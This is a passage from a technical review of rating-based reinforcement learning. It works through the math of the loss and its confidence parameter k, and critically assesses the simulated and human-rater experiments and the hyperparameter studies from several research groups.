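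$$\ln\frac{Q_\sigma(i)}{Q_\sigma(i-1)}=k\,(B_{i+1}-B_{i-1})(\tilde R-B_i).$$

The log-odds of the higher class are linear in the return. They are zero at the shared boundary, and their slope is $k$ times the combined width of the two classes. For "good" against "ok" at a return of 0.8 and $k=30$, the log-odds are $30\times0.55\times(-0.1)=-1.65$, which matches the probabilities of 0.16 and 0.84 above.

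The sign changes exactly at the boundary, so the most probable class is the one whose interval contains the return, whatever the value of $k$. White and colleagues wanted this property. But because of the slope, the boundary between two narrow classes is softer than the boundary between two wide ones. In the example, the "good" interval is 0.1 wide, so even the best of the six clips has only an 84% probability of "good" at $k=30$.

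The derivation also shows that the loss takes the order of the classes into account. In RbRL, all the class probabilities come from one number, and the loss is larger the further the label is from the return. At $k=30$, the clip at 0.8 adds 1.83 to the loss if the rater calls it "good" and 9.63 if the rater calls it "bad". The loss therefore reflects the fact that people confuse neighbouring labels more often than distant ones. Statisticians use models of this kind, called adjacent-category logit models, because they respect the order of the classes. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) argues for adding a second loss term because cross-entropy treats each class independently and so doesn't reflect that a rating of 3 is closer to 4 than to 1. That criticism applies to an ordinary classifier with a separate output for each class, but not to RbRL.

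With two classes, the formula becomes logistic regression:

$$P(\text{good})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\tilde R-B_1)}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the returns multiplied by $k$, for comparing the clip with an imaginary clip at the boundary. A two-class rating is mathematically a comparison with a reference clip that the rater keeps in mind. White and colleagues' user study used two classes, so its rating and comparison formulas were almost the same. The main differences were the question people answered, how fast they could answer it, and the rescaling.

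### What k stands for

White and colleagues describe $k$ as a parameter for the noisiness of the labels, but a larger $k$ means less noise, so its other name, the confidence index, is more accurate.

In the two-class formula, $k$ determines how reliable the rater is. With $k=30$ and a boundary at 0.5, the probability of "good" rises from 5% at a return of 0.4 to 95% at 0.6, so the rater is almost perfectly reliable except close to the boundary. With $k=1$, the rater does little better than guessing, since the probability of "good" is 38% for the worst clip in the dataset and 62% for the best.

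People are probably somewhere in between. The crowdworkers in Yu and colleagues' study repeated their own "good" or "bad" label 76.3% of the time. If the clips had been spread evenly over the range, the boundary had been in the middle, and errors had been independent, the formula would give that figure at a $k$ of about 8. The clips were probably less evenly spread, so this is only a rough guide. But the same calculation gives 93% agreement at $k=30$ and 51% at $k=1$, both far from the workers' rate.

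With more classes, there is another way to read $k$. The product in the exponent equals

$$(\tilde R-m_i)^2-\tfrac14 w_i^2,$$

where $m_i$ is the midpoint of class $i$ and $w_i$ is its width. If all the classes are equally wide, the width term cancels and the probability of each class is proportional to $e^{-k(\tilde R-m_i)^2}$. This is a bell curve around the return, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2k}$. At $k=30$ the standard deviation is 0.13, or about an eighth of the whole range. At $k=1$ it is 0.71.

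Adding classes makes each class narrower but doesn't change the width of the bell curve. With $n$ equal classes, the log-odds between a class and its neighbour are $k/n^2$ at the midpoint of the class. At $k=30$, a clip in the centre of a middle class therefore gets its own label with a probability of 93% with three classes, 62% with five and 52% with six. Keeping the log-odds of the three-class version with five classes would require a $k$ of about 83. Wu and colleagues set $k=30$ and tested two to six classes. As the number of classes increases in such an experiment, the assumed rater also becomes less reliable relative to the width of a class.

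### Where each label is most probable

White and colleagues state that the probability of a class is highest when the return is halfway between the class's two boundaries and falls steadily on either side. Kharyal and colleagues repeat this claim and base part of their criticism of the loss on it. The claim is true of the formula's numerator but not of the probability, because the denominator also changes with the return.

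The log-odds of the lowest class against every other class fall as the return rises, so its probability is highest at a return of 0. By the same argument, the highest class is most probable at 1. White and colleagues illustrate their claim with five equal classes and $k=30$. There, the lowest class has a probability of 76% at its midpoint of 0.1 and 92% at 0.

As a result, training with this loss pushes all the "good" clips towards the top of the range and all the "bad" clips towards the bottom, rather than gathering the "good" clips around the middle of the "good" interval. With two classes, neither label has a target in the middle of the range.

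The probability of each middle class does peak inside the range. With equal classes and $k=30$, the peak is almost exactly at the class's midpoint, but unequal classes shift it. In the six-clip example, "ok" runs from 0.45 to 0.9, with a midpoint of 0.675, and its probability peaks at 0.63 when $k=30$. When $k=1$, it peaks at 0.96, which is inside the interval for "good". So at $k=1$, an "ok" label on the clip at 0.8 raises the clip's predicted return, even after that return has crossed into "good", unless other clips prevent this. A small $k$ preserves the difference between the top and bottom classes much better than it preserves the classes in between.

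### Why losses at different k are not comparable

Suppose there are two classes with the boundary at 0.5, and a reward model has sorted the clips perfectly, with every "good" clip at 1 and every "bad" clip at 0. At $k=1$, each label has a probability of 62%, and the average loss is 0.47. This is the lowest possible loss, because no return lies further than 0.5 from the boundary. Moving the boundary towards one end would raise the maximum label probability for one class to at most 73%, but lower it towards 50% for the other.

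At $k=30$, the same reward model has a loss of 0.0000003. A loss of 0.47 at $k=30$ would mean that many labels were wrong or close to the boundary. With five equal classes and $k=1$, the limits are lower still. A "very good" clip at the top of the range gets its label with a probability of only 26%, compared with 20% for a blind guess.

Rose and colleagues use training loss to judge how well a reward model fits the ratings. This works for comparing reward models trained with the same $k$ and the same number of classes, but it doesn't help in choosing $k$. The share of clips that fall in the interval of their own label is a fairer measure, since the most probable class doesn't depend on $k$. For the reward model in the table above, all six clips fall in the correct interval at both values of $k$.

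### What wrong labels do

How much a wrong label matters depends on the gradient of the loss. For a clip with label $c$, and again with the boundaries fixed, the gradient with respect to the normalized return is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\tilde R}=2k\,(\bar m-m_c),\qquad \bar m=\sum_j Q_\sigma(j)\,m_j.$$

Here $\bar m$ is the average of the class midpoints, weighted by their probabilities. Training raises the return if the midpoint of the labelled class is above this average and lowers it if the midpoint is below. Kharyal and colleagues include the return in their version of this derivative, but that term always cancels because the probabilities sum to 1.

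When $k$ is small, the probabilities hardly change across the range, so $\bar m$ hardly changes either. The gradient then depends mostly on the label and very little on where the clip already is. The table gives the size of the upward push on a clip labelled "good", with two classes and a boundary at 0.5:

| Normalized return | Push at k = 1 | Push at k = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 30 |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 30 |
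| 0.5 | 0.50 | 15 |
| 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.00001 |

A higher learning rate can compensate for the smaller numbers in the middle column, but not for how similar they are to each other. At $k=1$, an update pushes a clip at the wrong end of the range only 1.6 times as hard as one at the right end. At $k=30$, the ratio is more than three million.

Suppose a rater sees ten nearly identical clips of good walking, all with a normalized return of 0.9, and mislabels one of them as "bad". At $k=1$, the nine correct labels push the return up with a total force of 3.6 and the wrong one pushes it down with 0.6, so the clips continue towards the top of the range despite the mistake. At $k=30$, the nine correct labels push with a total force of only 0.002 and the wrong one with 30. If the network gives all ten clips the same return, that return falls until the formula predicts "good" 90%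 of the time, which happens at 0.57, just above the boundary. The network could instead memorise the mislabelled clip. This would reduce the loss more at $k=30$, where the wrong label initially adds 12 to the loss, compared with 0.9 at $k=1$.

A small $k$ therefore works somewhat like a majority vote, which protects the reward model against scattered mistakes. However, clips the model already classifies correctly still influence training almost as much as borderline ones, so training doesn't concentrate on the unclear cases. No value of $k$ helps when most of the labels on some kind of behaviour are wrong.

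RbRL could also borrow Christiano and colleagues' assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time. With two classes and $k=30$, this would reduce the push from a wrong label at the far end of the range from 30 to about 0.0002, while keeping the boundary sharp. White and colleagues' formula does not allow for random answers. It attributes every error to a return close to a boundary, so a mistake by a rater who looked away for a moment counts as strong evidence about the return.

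Luu and colleagues deal with wrong labels by replacing cross-entropy with the mean absolute error between the label and the class probabilities. This multiplies each clip's gradient by twice the probability of its label, so labels to which the model assigns very low probability have little influence. But the paper gives the class formula without $k$, which is equivalent to setting $k=1$. With two classes and a boundary at 0.5, the multiplier then lies between 0.75 and 1.25, so changing the loss would make little difference to any single clip's gradient.

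Wrong labels also affect the loss by moving the boundaries, which depend on the class counts. If the rater of the six clips calls the clip at 0.5 "bad" instead of "ok", the counts become 4, 1 and 1, and the lower boundary moves from 0.45 to 0.65. The mislabelled clip now lies well inside the "bad" interval and adds almost nothing to the loss. If the rater instead calls the best clip "bad", the counts become 4, 2 and 0, and the lower boundary also moves to 0.65. The clip at 0.5, correctly labelled "ok", is now on the wrong side of the boundary and adds 4.5 to the loss at $k=30$. The effect is large here only because there are six clips. In a set of 1,000, a single wrong label moves a boundary past one clip at most, and errors in opposite directions cancel. But if a rater errs mostly in one direction, for example by marking tired-looking but adequate gaits as "bad", the boundary moves past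 one clip for each uncancelled error.

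## The first experiments with simulated and human raters

White and colleagues presented the first evidence for RbRL at the AI conference AAAI in 2024. Their raters were a program, one of the researchers, and twenty people who were new to the simulated robots. In later work that built on these experiments, Rose and colleagues retuned the method's settings, Wu and colleagues added a second term to its loss, and Kharyal and colleagues replaced the loss with one based on ranking.

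### Simulated raters

The simulated tests used two tasks from the B-Pref benchmark, Walker and the four-legged Quadruped. White and colleagues also took their network structures and hyperparameters from B-Pref and used its preference method as the baseline. Each method received 1,000 answers on Walker and 2,000 on Quadruped, with ten runs per setting. Both methods queried the clips on which the predictions of several reward models differed most.

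The simulated rater's bins evenly divided the largest possible range of returns for a segment. For comparisons, the simulated rater always picked the segment with the higher return.

On Walker, performance improved as the number of rating classes increased, and ratings with five or six classes beat comparisons. On Quadruped, ratings with two or three classes beat comparisons, but performance fell as the number of classes increased. White and colleagues suggest that their evenly spaced boundaries may have caused this decline and expect better-placed boundaries to help.

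One problem with that explanation is that, with equal bins, a clip's six-class label determines its two-class and three-class labels. If returns run from 0 to 50, six bins have boundaries at 8.3, 16.7, 25, 33.3 and 41.7, which include the boundaries for three bins (16.7 and 33.3) and for two (25). Going from three classes to six therefore only adds information. If performance fell anyway, and not by chance, the likelier cause is the way RbRL fits the labels. Kharyal and colleagues' simulated tests also suggest this, since RbRL got worse when they varied the number of classes, while their own ranking loss remained stable.

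Walker may have improved with six classes because its labels start to differ much sooner. A walker that keeps falling over earns little reward, so with two classes nearly all its early clips score below 25 and get the label "bad". With six classes, a clip leaves the lowest class at 8.3. But the same should be true of Quadruped, so this doesn't explain why the two robots gave opposite results.

RbRL's wins also came from half as many clips as the baseline used. Both methods received the same number of answers, but a rater who compares clips has to assess two for each answer, as Kharyal and colleagues point out about their own experiments. However, the baseline's simulated teacher couldn't declare ties. If it could have, the baseline might have been harder to beat on Quadruped, judging by Cheng and colleagues' results.

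### How many classes a person can use

White and colleagues next tested different numbers of rating classes with a human rater, one of the paper's authors. The author rated clips of Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, using scales of two to eight classes, with three runs for each scale. Scales with three to seven classes did better than those with two or eight.

The researchers argue that more classes usually help until the rater can no longer give each one a clear meaning. "Bad", "ok" and "good" are easy to tell apart, but few people could say what separates a 5 from a 6 on an eight-class scale, so raters would probably use that scale less consistently.

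This is plausible, but the test is weak evidence for it. Even if the number of classes made no difference, two and eight would be the two worst scales by chance one time in 21. The author also knew which scale was in use, and could have become better at judging Cheetah over the 21 runs. Inconsistent rating can't be the whole explanation, because extra classes also hurt results on Quadruped, where the rater was a perfectly consistent program. The best range for an author may also not suit other people, since participants in Kharyal and colleagues' study chose up to 12 classes.

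### The user study

Twenty people without expert knowledge took part in the user study. Seven taught Cheetah to run, seven taught Swimmer, a simulated snake-like robot, to swim, and six taught Hopper to do a backflip. Everyone used both ratings and comparisons, in random order. They used one method for 30 minutes, filled in a questionnaire, took a ten-minute break, and then did the same with the other method. At the end, they answered questions comparing the two.

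The ratings had only two classes, "good" and "bad", although two classes had been one of the weakest settings in the author's test. Before starting, participants watched sample videos of desired and undesired behaviour. The videos probably helped the ratings more than the comparisons, because they gave people a standard to rate against.

The robot learned while the participants gave their answers, and training then continued without them up to 4 million steps. Nobody corrected the behaviour that appeared later, so, as with Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent, the final scores may understate how well either method could perform with feedback throughout.

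White and colleagues report that on Swimmer and Cheetah, ratings did at least as well as comparisons, and reward rose quickly early in training. The two methods performed similarly on Cheetah. One participant's Cheetah run with ratings failed, ending with a reward below −10, while every other run with either method ended above zero and usually above 20. One such run matters a lot with seven participants, since a final reward of −10 would pull the average down to 15.7 even if the other six runs all ended at 20.

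White and colleagues think some participants may not have understood the Cheetah task, and argue that the average over people who did reasonably well is more meaningful. They therefore also plot the three best participants for each task. Among these, ratings consistently beat comparisons and the robots learned faster.

This second analysis is weak evidence because the researchers picked the participants by their results, which favours the method with more variable scores. In a group of seven with normally distributed scores, the top three average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. If two methods are equally good on average but have standard deviations of 10 and 5 points, comparing the top three from each will make the more variable method look about 4 points better. The failed run suggests that ratings were the more variable method on Cheetah. A method for non-experts also has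 to cope with confusion about the task. A person who is unsure what good running looks like might call almost every clip "bad", and the reward model would learn very little from those ratings.

One author also tried both methods on Cheetah and Swimmer, with one run each. Ratings did better on both tasks given the same amount of time, and the author's runs did better than the non-experts' with either method. But the author knew which method the paper was proposing, and a single run can't show how much of the difference was luck.

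Both methods taught Hopper to flip. White and colleagues watched videos of the best robot from each method and thought the flip learned from ratings looked more like what they had wanted. This is an informal judgement of the best of six attempts per method. A much better test would have been to have outsiders score all twelve policies without knowing which method had produced each one.

### What the participants reported

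After each session, participants reported how mentally demanding the work was, how successful they had been, how hard they had worked, and how insecure or discouraged they had felt. Their answers suggest that comparisons were more demanding and discouraging than ratings. When they compared the methods directly, they also said they had accomplished the task better with ratings.

However, participants liked the two methods equally. White and colleagues found this surprising, and mention one participant who preferred comparisons because they were more challenging. They conclude that liking is very subjective and that the answers to this question are less informative than the others. Liking is subjective, but a feeling of success is too, so it would be more consistent to treat the whole questionnaire as a report of how the work felt.

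Kharyal and colleagues later cite the study for the claim that people have "greater task success" when they give ratings, but the questionnaire measured how successful people thought they were. The evidence on how well the robots performed is more mixed, at least for Cheetah.

### Time per answer

Participants gave an average of 14.03 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute. The other figures in this table follow from those two, assuming nobody saw the same clip twice.

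| | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per minute | 14.03 | 8.7 |
| Seconds per answer | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| Answers in 30 minutes | 421 | 261 |
| Clips assessed in 30 minutes | 421 | 522 |

A comparison took about 60% longer than a rating. For Cheetah it took more than twice as long, which White and colleagues attribute mainly to people having to choose between very similar clips. The difference was smaller for Swimmer and Hopper, where the goals were more complicated and ratings took more thought.

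It is unclear how far these speeds apply elsewhere. Christiano and colleagues used clips of the same length, and their contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to answer the average comparison. That is 12 to 20 comparisons a minute, about as fast as White and colleagues' participants gave ratings. But the contractors had far more practice, because they judged hundreds or thousands of pairs per task. Differences in the interface may also matter, and White and colleagues' speeds include any pauses, because they counted the answers people gave in half an hour.

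Older evidence appears to contradict them. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site, with 100 people per task. Some estimated a number for each item, and others said which of two items had the higher number. Comparing was faster in all seven tasks. For example, the median person took 70 seconds to estimate the ages of ten people from photographs, but 31 seconds to say who was older in each pair.

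But these times are for a whole task, and the people who compared items saw them in pairs. If each photograph appeared in one pair, they made five comparisons in 31 seconds, or one every 6.2 seconds, while each age estimate took 7 seconds. On the same assumption, workers who judged how relevant images were to a search query took 10.5 seconds per comparison and 9.3 seconds per score. In both tasks, therefore, the two kinds of answer took similar amounts of time. Typing a number is also slower than choosing between "good" and "bad".

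The two studies mostly agree when time is measured per clip. White and colleagues' participants also spent less time on each clip when comparing (3.4 seconds) than when rating (4.3 seconds). They gave each rating faster than each comparison only because a rating involved one clip instead of two.

### How much a rating can convey

A rating can't convey more information than the entropy of the labels,

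$$H=-\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}p_i\log_2 p_i\;\le\;\log_2 n,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of clips that get label $i$. A rater reaches the limit of $\log_2 n$ only by using all the classes equally often and never making a mistake.

A rating with two classes, as in the user study, carries at most 1 bit, the same as a comparison without ties, so the argument that ratings carry more information doesn't apply. Any advantage must have come from the number of answers or from what the answers were about.

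At one bit per answer, half an hour of ratings can convey up to 421 bits, and half an hour of comparisons up to 261. This gap could nearly disappear if people could also declare ties, as they could in Christiano and colleagues' interface. A comparison would then have three possible answers and could convey up to 1.58 bits, raising the total for half an hour of comparisons to 414 bits, provided that ties didn't slow people down.

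Ratings also lose some of their advantage over comparisons when the classes are unequal. If 85% of clips get the same label, a two-class rating conveys at most 0.61 bits, and a minute of ratings then conveys slightly less information than a minute of comparisons. Comparisons largely avoid this problem because raters usually prefer one of the two clips, and the preferred clip is equally likely to be on the left or the right.

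Which method conveys more information per minute also depends on how often people make mistakes. Suppose the classes are equally common and mistakes are random. If people never err when comparing, ratings convey more per minute only if fewer than about 7% of them are wrong. If people get 10% of comparisons wrong, that threshold rises to about 18%. Yu and colleagues' crowdworkers would fall between the two thresholds, with an error rate of about 14% on these assumptions, estimated from how often they repeated their own two-class labels. White and colleagues didn't measure how often their participants made mistakes, so their speeds alone can't show which method conveyed more.

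The other possible source of an advantage is that ratings put all the clips on a common scale. If one clip is rated "good" and another is rated "bad" ten minutes later, the first should have the higher return, although nobody compared them. If 421 ratings are split evenly between the two classes, they order about 44,000 pairs of clips. These pairs aren't independent evidence, because they all come from the same 421 ratings. But 261 comparisons order only 261 pairs directly, and the reward model must infer the order of other pairs from what the clips have in common. White and colleagues call this the more global value of ratings, and expect it to matter most when the environment is large or the questions are chosen carelessly.

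The absolute information in the labels makes clips from different moments comparable, as long as the rater's standard doesn't drift. This helps even though RbRL's rescaling prevents the agent from learning how good its behaviour is overall.

The simulated result on Quadruped is the best evidence that something besides speed matters. Two-class ratings beat comparisons there, even though both methods used the same number of answers and each answer could convey at most 1 bit. The common scale may be the reason, but the baseline's lack of ties or the different loss could also explain the result. On Walker, White and colleagues report a win for ratings only with five and six classes, where each rating could convey more than twice as much information as a comparison.

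In the user study, White and colleagues gave both methods the same amount of time. This is the right test for someone who pays raters by the hour, but it doesn't show how much of any advantage came from collecting more answers in that time. To measure that, the study would also have needed some participants to give the same number of answers with each method.

Participants in the study gave 14 ratings a minute, but with only two classes. White and colleagues don't report how fast people rate with five. At the same speed, five-class ratings of 2.3 bits each would provide about 33 bits a minute, nearly four times the limit for comparisons. The actual rate is probably lower, because choosing among five labels is likely to take longer and lead to more disagreements.

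### Reservations of White and colleagues

White and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how inconsistent tired raters become and how much harm it does. Drifting standards should affect comparisons less. Shah and colleagues note that evaluators' biases can change over time and that comparisons avoid this kind of miscalibration, because a person who has become stricter is equally strict about both clips.

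White and colleagues also expect RbRL to learn a less refined reward than comparisons would, because it doesn't distinguish between clips with the same label. Once Cheetah runs acceptably, two-class labels don't separate an excellent run from a decent one. They suggest using ratings first to teach the general idea of the task, then comparisons between selected clips to refine it, but they did not test this.

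The same problem makes the classes more unequal as the robot improves, since more of its clips deserve the top label. White and colleagues warn that longer training may then stop improving the reward model. Their user study couldn't show how serious this is, because participants stopped rating after 30 minutes, when the robots still had much to learn.

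## How hyperparameters change the results

Training a reward model with RbRL requires choosing many settings in advance, such as the sharpness parameter $k$ and the network size. White and colleagues took most of theirs from earlier work on comparisons. In January 2025, Rose and colleagues, from the same group, tried other values. They call their paper a work in progress, and several experiments were still running when they released it.

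All the raters were simulated, with equal bins and no mistakes. They gave 1,000 ratings for Walker and 2,000 each for Quadruped and Cheetah. The policies were trained with PPO. Most experiments had three or five runs per setting, but the paper doesn't give the number of runs for the experiments on $k$ and on network layers.

Rose and colleagues varied eight hyperparameters to try to stop RbRL from getting worse as the number of rating classes increases. They attribute this decline to class imbalance. Most ratings arrive early, when a random policy produces clips of uneven quality, so some classes get many ratings and others almost none. Three of the hyperparameters are specific to RbRL: the value of $k$, the formula for class probabilities, and the position of the rater's class boundaries. The other five are ordinary choices in training a neural network.

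### The sharpness parameter

The table gives the average episode return with White and colleagues' formula at five values of $k$. The maximum return is 1,000. The paper doesn't label the spreads for these results, but it calls them standard errors in its dropout table, and the calculations below treat them as standard errors too.

| k | Walker, 2 classes | Walker, 6 classes | Quadruped, 2 classes | Quadruped, 6 classes | Cheetah, 2 classes | Cheetah, 6 classes |
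|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 889 ± 28 | 915 ± 5 | 133 ± 30 | 228 ± 228 | 444 ± 29 | 403 ± 13 |
| 0.5 | 891 ± 40 | 916 ± 3 | 178 ± 25 | 370 ± 114 | 372 ± 6 | 453 ± 23 |
| 1 | 923 ± 3 | 931 ± 9 | 149 ± 28 | 478 ± 138 | 481 ± 13 | 413 ± 25 |
| 5 | 873 ± 2 | 914 ± 5 | 248 ± 93 | 474 ± 138 | 455 ± 27 | 324 ± 69 |
| 10 | 839 ± 24 | 912 ± 1 | 197 ± 94 | 381 ± 192 | 427 ± 75 | 420 ± 29 |

Setting $k=1$ gives the highest score in four of the six columns, and Rose and colleagues recommend a value near 1. But its leads are small. On Quadruped with six classes, it scores 4 points higher than $k=5$, with a standard error of 138 on each score. If $k$ made no difference, one of the five values would still score highest in at least four columns about 8% of the time. An analysis of variance on these means and standard errors shows no significant effect of $k$ in any column, whether each score comes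 from three, five or ten runs.

There is also a reason to expect the three smallest values of $k$ to train similar reward models. Kharyal and colleagues show that the gradient of the loss contains $k$ as a factor. Adam and AdamW, the two optimizers in this study, divide each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a constant factor mostly cancels. The remaining effect of $k$ is on how the gradient for a clip varies with the clip's current return. With two equal classes, the gradient for a clip at the wrong end of the range is 1.6 times that for a clip at the right end when $k=1$, 1.3 times when $k=0.5$, and 1.05 times when $k=0.1$. The gradient is therefore nearly flat across the range for all three values.

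Yet the two-class Cheetah scores are 444, 372 and 481. The last two are eight standard errors apart, more likely because the standard errors are too small than because of a real difference. A handful of runs can give similar scores by chance. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, shows this with 20 runs per method on eight tasks. On two of the tasks, the confidence interval from the first three runs was narrower than the one from all 20. Typically, the 95% interval extended about 40% of the mean to either side with three runs, and 22% with five.

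The experiment also can't show which $k$ suits human raters. A small $k$ protects the reward model from scattered mistakes, but the simulated raters made none. A useful test would add mistakes to the simulated labels and then vary $k$. Kharyal and colleagues later added mistakes by moving some labels into a neighbouring class, but they did this to compare loss functions rather than values of $k$.

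The clearest pattern in the table is that six classes beat two on Quadruped, both at every value of $k$ and in all five tests with the other probability formula. If the number of classes didn't matter, ten results in the same direction would occur only about 0.2% of the time. White and colleagues had found that two or three classes worked best on this robot, so the problem that Rose and colleagues wanted to fix doesn't appear in their own Quadruped scores. On Cheetah, two classes and six classes each win five of the ten tests. The Quadruped results may differ between the two papers because Rose and colleagues divided an arbitrary maximum reward into bins, while White and colleagues divided the largest possible one, so the labels may have separated different clips.

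### A formula based on midpoints

White and colleagues' formula multiplies a clip's distances from the two boundaries of a class. Call it the boundary formula. Rose and colleagues propose a *midpoint formula*, which uses the squared distance from the middle of the class:

$$Q'_\sigma(i)=\frac{e^{-k(\tilde R(\sigma)-m_i)^2}}{\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}e^{-k(\tilde R(\sigma)-m_j)^2}},\qquad m_i=\frac{B_i+B_{i+1}}{2}.$$

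They describe it as a more direct measure of how far a clip is from its class, but the two formulas are almost the same. The exponent in the boundary formula is that of the midpoint formula plus $k\,w_i^2/4$, where $w_i$ is again the width of class $i$. This extra term doesn't depend on the clip, so for any two classes $i$ and $j$ the log-odds differ by a constant:

$$\ln\frac{Q_\sigma(i)}{Q_\sigma(j)}-\ln\frac{Q'_\sigma(i)}{Q'_\sigma(j)}=\frac{k}{4}\left(w_i^2-w_j^2\right).$$

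If all the classes are equally wide, the right-hand side is zero and the formulas are identical. Otherwise, the boundary formula gives wider classes a bonus. Equal bins in the simulated rater don't guarantee equal class widths, because the widths depend on the predicted returns.

In the earlier example with six clips, the widths of "bad", "ok" and "good" were 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. For the clip with a normalized return of 0.8, the boundary formula at $k=30$ gives "ok" a probability of 84% and "good" 16%, while the midpoint formula gives 55% and 45%. The midpoint formula makes the narrow class more probable, but a clip's most probable label is no longer always the one whose interval contains its return, as White and colleagues wanted. "Good" becomes more probable than "ok" at a return of 0.81, although the boundary between them is at 0.9. At $k=1$, switching formulas changes the probabilities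 for the clip at 0.8 by only about one percentage point.

Because the widths add up to 1, the difference in log-odds cannot exceed $k/4$. The next table compares that limit with the scores on Quadruped with six classes.

| k | Largest possible difference in log-odds | Boundary formula | Midpoint formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 228 ± 228 | 615 ± 164 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 370 ± 114 | 406 ± 173 |
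| 1 | 0.25 | 478 ± 138 | 560 ± 192 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 474 ± 138 | 446 ± 154 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 381 ± 192 | 196 ± 13 |

The scores differ most at $k=0.1$, where the formulas are most alike. A difference of 0.025 in log-odds changes a probability by at most 0.6 percentage points, which can't plausibly raise a robot's score from 228 to 615. A tiny change in the loss can still alter the course of a run, but so can a different random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices). The two averages in this row differ by a factor of 2.7 even though the methods are in effect the same.

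The ten Quadruped scores in the table range from 196 to 615, a spread of 419 points. If all ten settings were equally good and each average had a standard error of 160, about what the paper reports, chance alone would produce a spread of roughly 490 on average. So these scores don't show that any one formula or value of $k$ is better on this task.

The entry 228 ± 228 is odd. When scores can't be negative, the standard error equals the mean only if one run scored above zero and all the others scored exactly zero. With three runs, the scores would have to be 685, 0 and 0, which is hard to believe for a robot whose lowest average in any other setting was 102. A copying error seems more likely, though less extreme scores would also fit if the second number is really a standard deviation. Another entry in the paper's tables also has a reported error equal to its mean.

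Large differences between identical runs are common in reinforcement learning. In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) ran DQN, a standard algorithm, 250 times on a simple pole-balancing task with the same settings. About 70% of the runs ended near a score of 20 and 30% near 250, with few in between. Somebody who did only three runs would have a 34% chance of seeing none near 250, and could easily conclude that the algorithm fails. They would have a 22% chance of seeing two or three, and could easily conclude that it mostly works. The wide spreads on Quadruped suggest that some runs learned to walk and others didn't, but the averages aren't enough to confirm this.

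### Stricter and more lenient raters

People differ in how good a clip has to be before they call it "good". Rose and colleagues model this by varying the maximum reward that the simulated rater divides into bins. They tried maximums of 15, 20, 25 and 30 on Cheetah, with five runs each. With two classes, the boundary between "bad" and "good" is half the maximum (7.5, 10, 12.5 or 15), so a higher maximum makes the rater stricter. For example, the rater calls a clip with a reward of 11 "good" when the maximum is 15 or 20, and "bad" when it is 25 or 30.

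RbRL sets its own boundaries from the number of clips in each class, so it should adapt to a strict rater. But strictness also determines which clips the labels can separate. Early in training, a very strict rater calls almost everything "bad", which leaves the reward model little to learn from. A very lenient rater causes the same problem later by calling almost everything "good". The best average score on Cheetah in the $k$ table is 481, or about 24 per 50 steps. If the segments were 50 steps long, as in White and colleagues' experiments, all four two-class raters would label a typical clip of a robot running this well "good". Only the strictest six-class rater, whose top class starts at 25, would have a higher label left for better running.

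With the boundary formula, a maximum of 25 worked best for two classes and 20 for six. With the midpoint formula, 15 worked best for both. Rose and colleagues conclude that the rater's criteria matter and that the midpoint formula is more stable across them. They may be right, but 15 was the lowest maximum they tried, so an even more lenient rater might have done better. They also don't report the $k$ they used. If it was near the recommended value of 1, the formulas differed by at most 0.25 in log-odds, and it's hard to see why one would work best with a strict rater and the other with a lenient one.

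This experiment measures how much the final performance depends on who does the rating. It doesn't test rater consistency, because each simulated rater kept the same boundary for every clip. Rose and colleagues also didn't combine labels from a strict and a lenient rater in one dataset, as someone who hires several raters would have to do.

The study gives only indirect evidence of how well the reward model fits the ratings. Rose and colleagues attribute several results to overfitting, which happens when a network memorises its training labels and does badly on new clips. But the results they report are episode returns. To show overfitting, they would have had to compare the reward model's accuracy on its training labels with its accuracy on labels it hadn't seen.

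### The network and its training

The largest claimed gain comes from changing the activation function, which a network applies to the output of its units. Rose and colleagues compared Sigmoid, Tanh, LeCun Tanh and ArcTan on Walker, with five runs per setting. Tanh, which White and colleagues had used, did reasonably well except with two classes. ArcTan was the best and most stable overall. On Cheetah with two classes, ArcTan raised the score from 130 to almost 300, which seems to be the basis for their claim that tuning can improve performance by 100%. On Quadruped, it did better than Tanh with two classes and about the same with three.

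ArcTan is the only one of the four with a different basic shape, since Sigmoid and LeCun Tanh are Tanh stretched or shifted. It flattens much more slowly than Tanh. At an input of 5, its slope is about 200 times that of Tanh, so training can still correct a unit that has drifted to an extreme value. This could explain an advantage, although the paper doesn't give a reason.

The Cheetah result is still weak evidence, because the starting score of 130 is so low. In the experiments on $k$, Cheetah with two classes scored between 354 and 481 in all ten settings, and one score in the dropout table is 584. Even the improved score of almost 300 with ArcTan is below all of these. Something other than the activation function must have lowered the Cheetah scores in that experiment, and ArcTan may only have partly offset it.

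Rose and colleagues compared two optimizers, Adam and AdamW, on Walker over five runs. Both adjust the step size separately for each weight, and AdamW also shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, which discourages memorising the training data. AdamW did better overall and its results varied less with the number of rating classes, but Adam did better when there were few classes.

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each update. On Walker, a rate of 0.0005 gave the best overall results over three runs, but it wasn't the best with six classes.

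The number of hidden layers determines how complicated a reward function the network can represent. On Cheetah with two classes, two layers did best under both probability formulas, and three did reasonably well. The researchers suspect that the three-layer network overfits. Tests on the other two robots were still in progress.

Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, so that the network can't rely on any one of them. Rose and colleagues tested several rates on all three robots, with two and six classes and both formulas, which makes twelve combinations with three runs each. In eleven of them, some rate of dropout beat no dropout. This is weaker evidence for dropout than the count suggests, because it compares the best of several rates with a single alternative. If dropout had no effect, the best of $d$ rates would still beat no dropout with probability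 $d/(d+1)$, which is 75% for three rates and 83% for five. The best rate also changed from case to case, and Rose and colleagues warn that a badly chosen one can lower performance a lot. Both findings are roughly what one would expect if much of the difference between rates were luck.

### Picking the best of many settings

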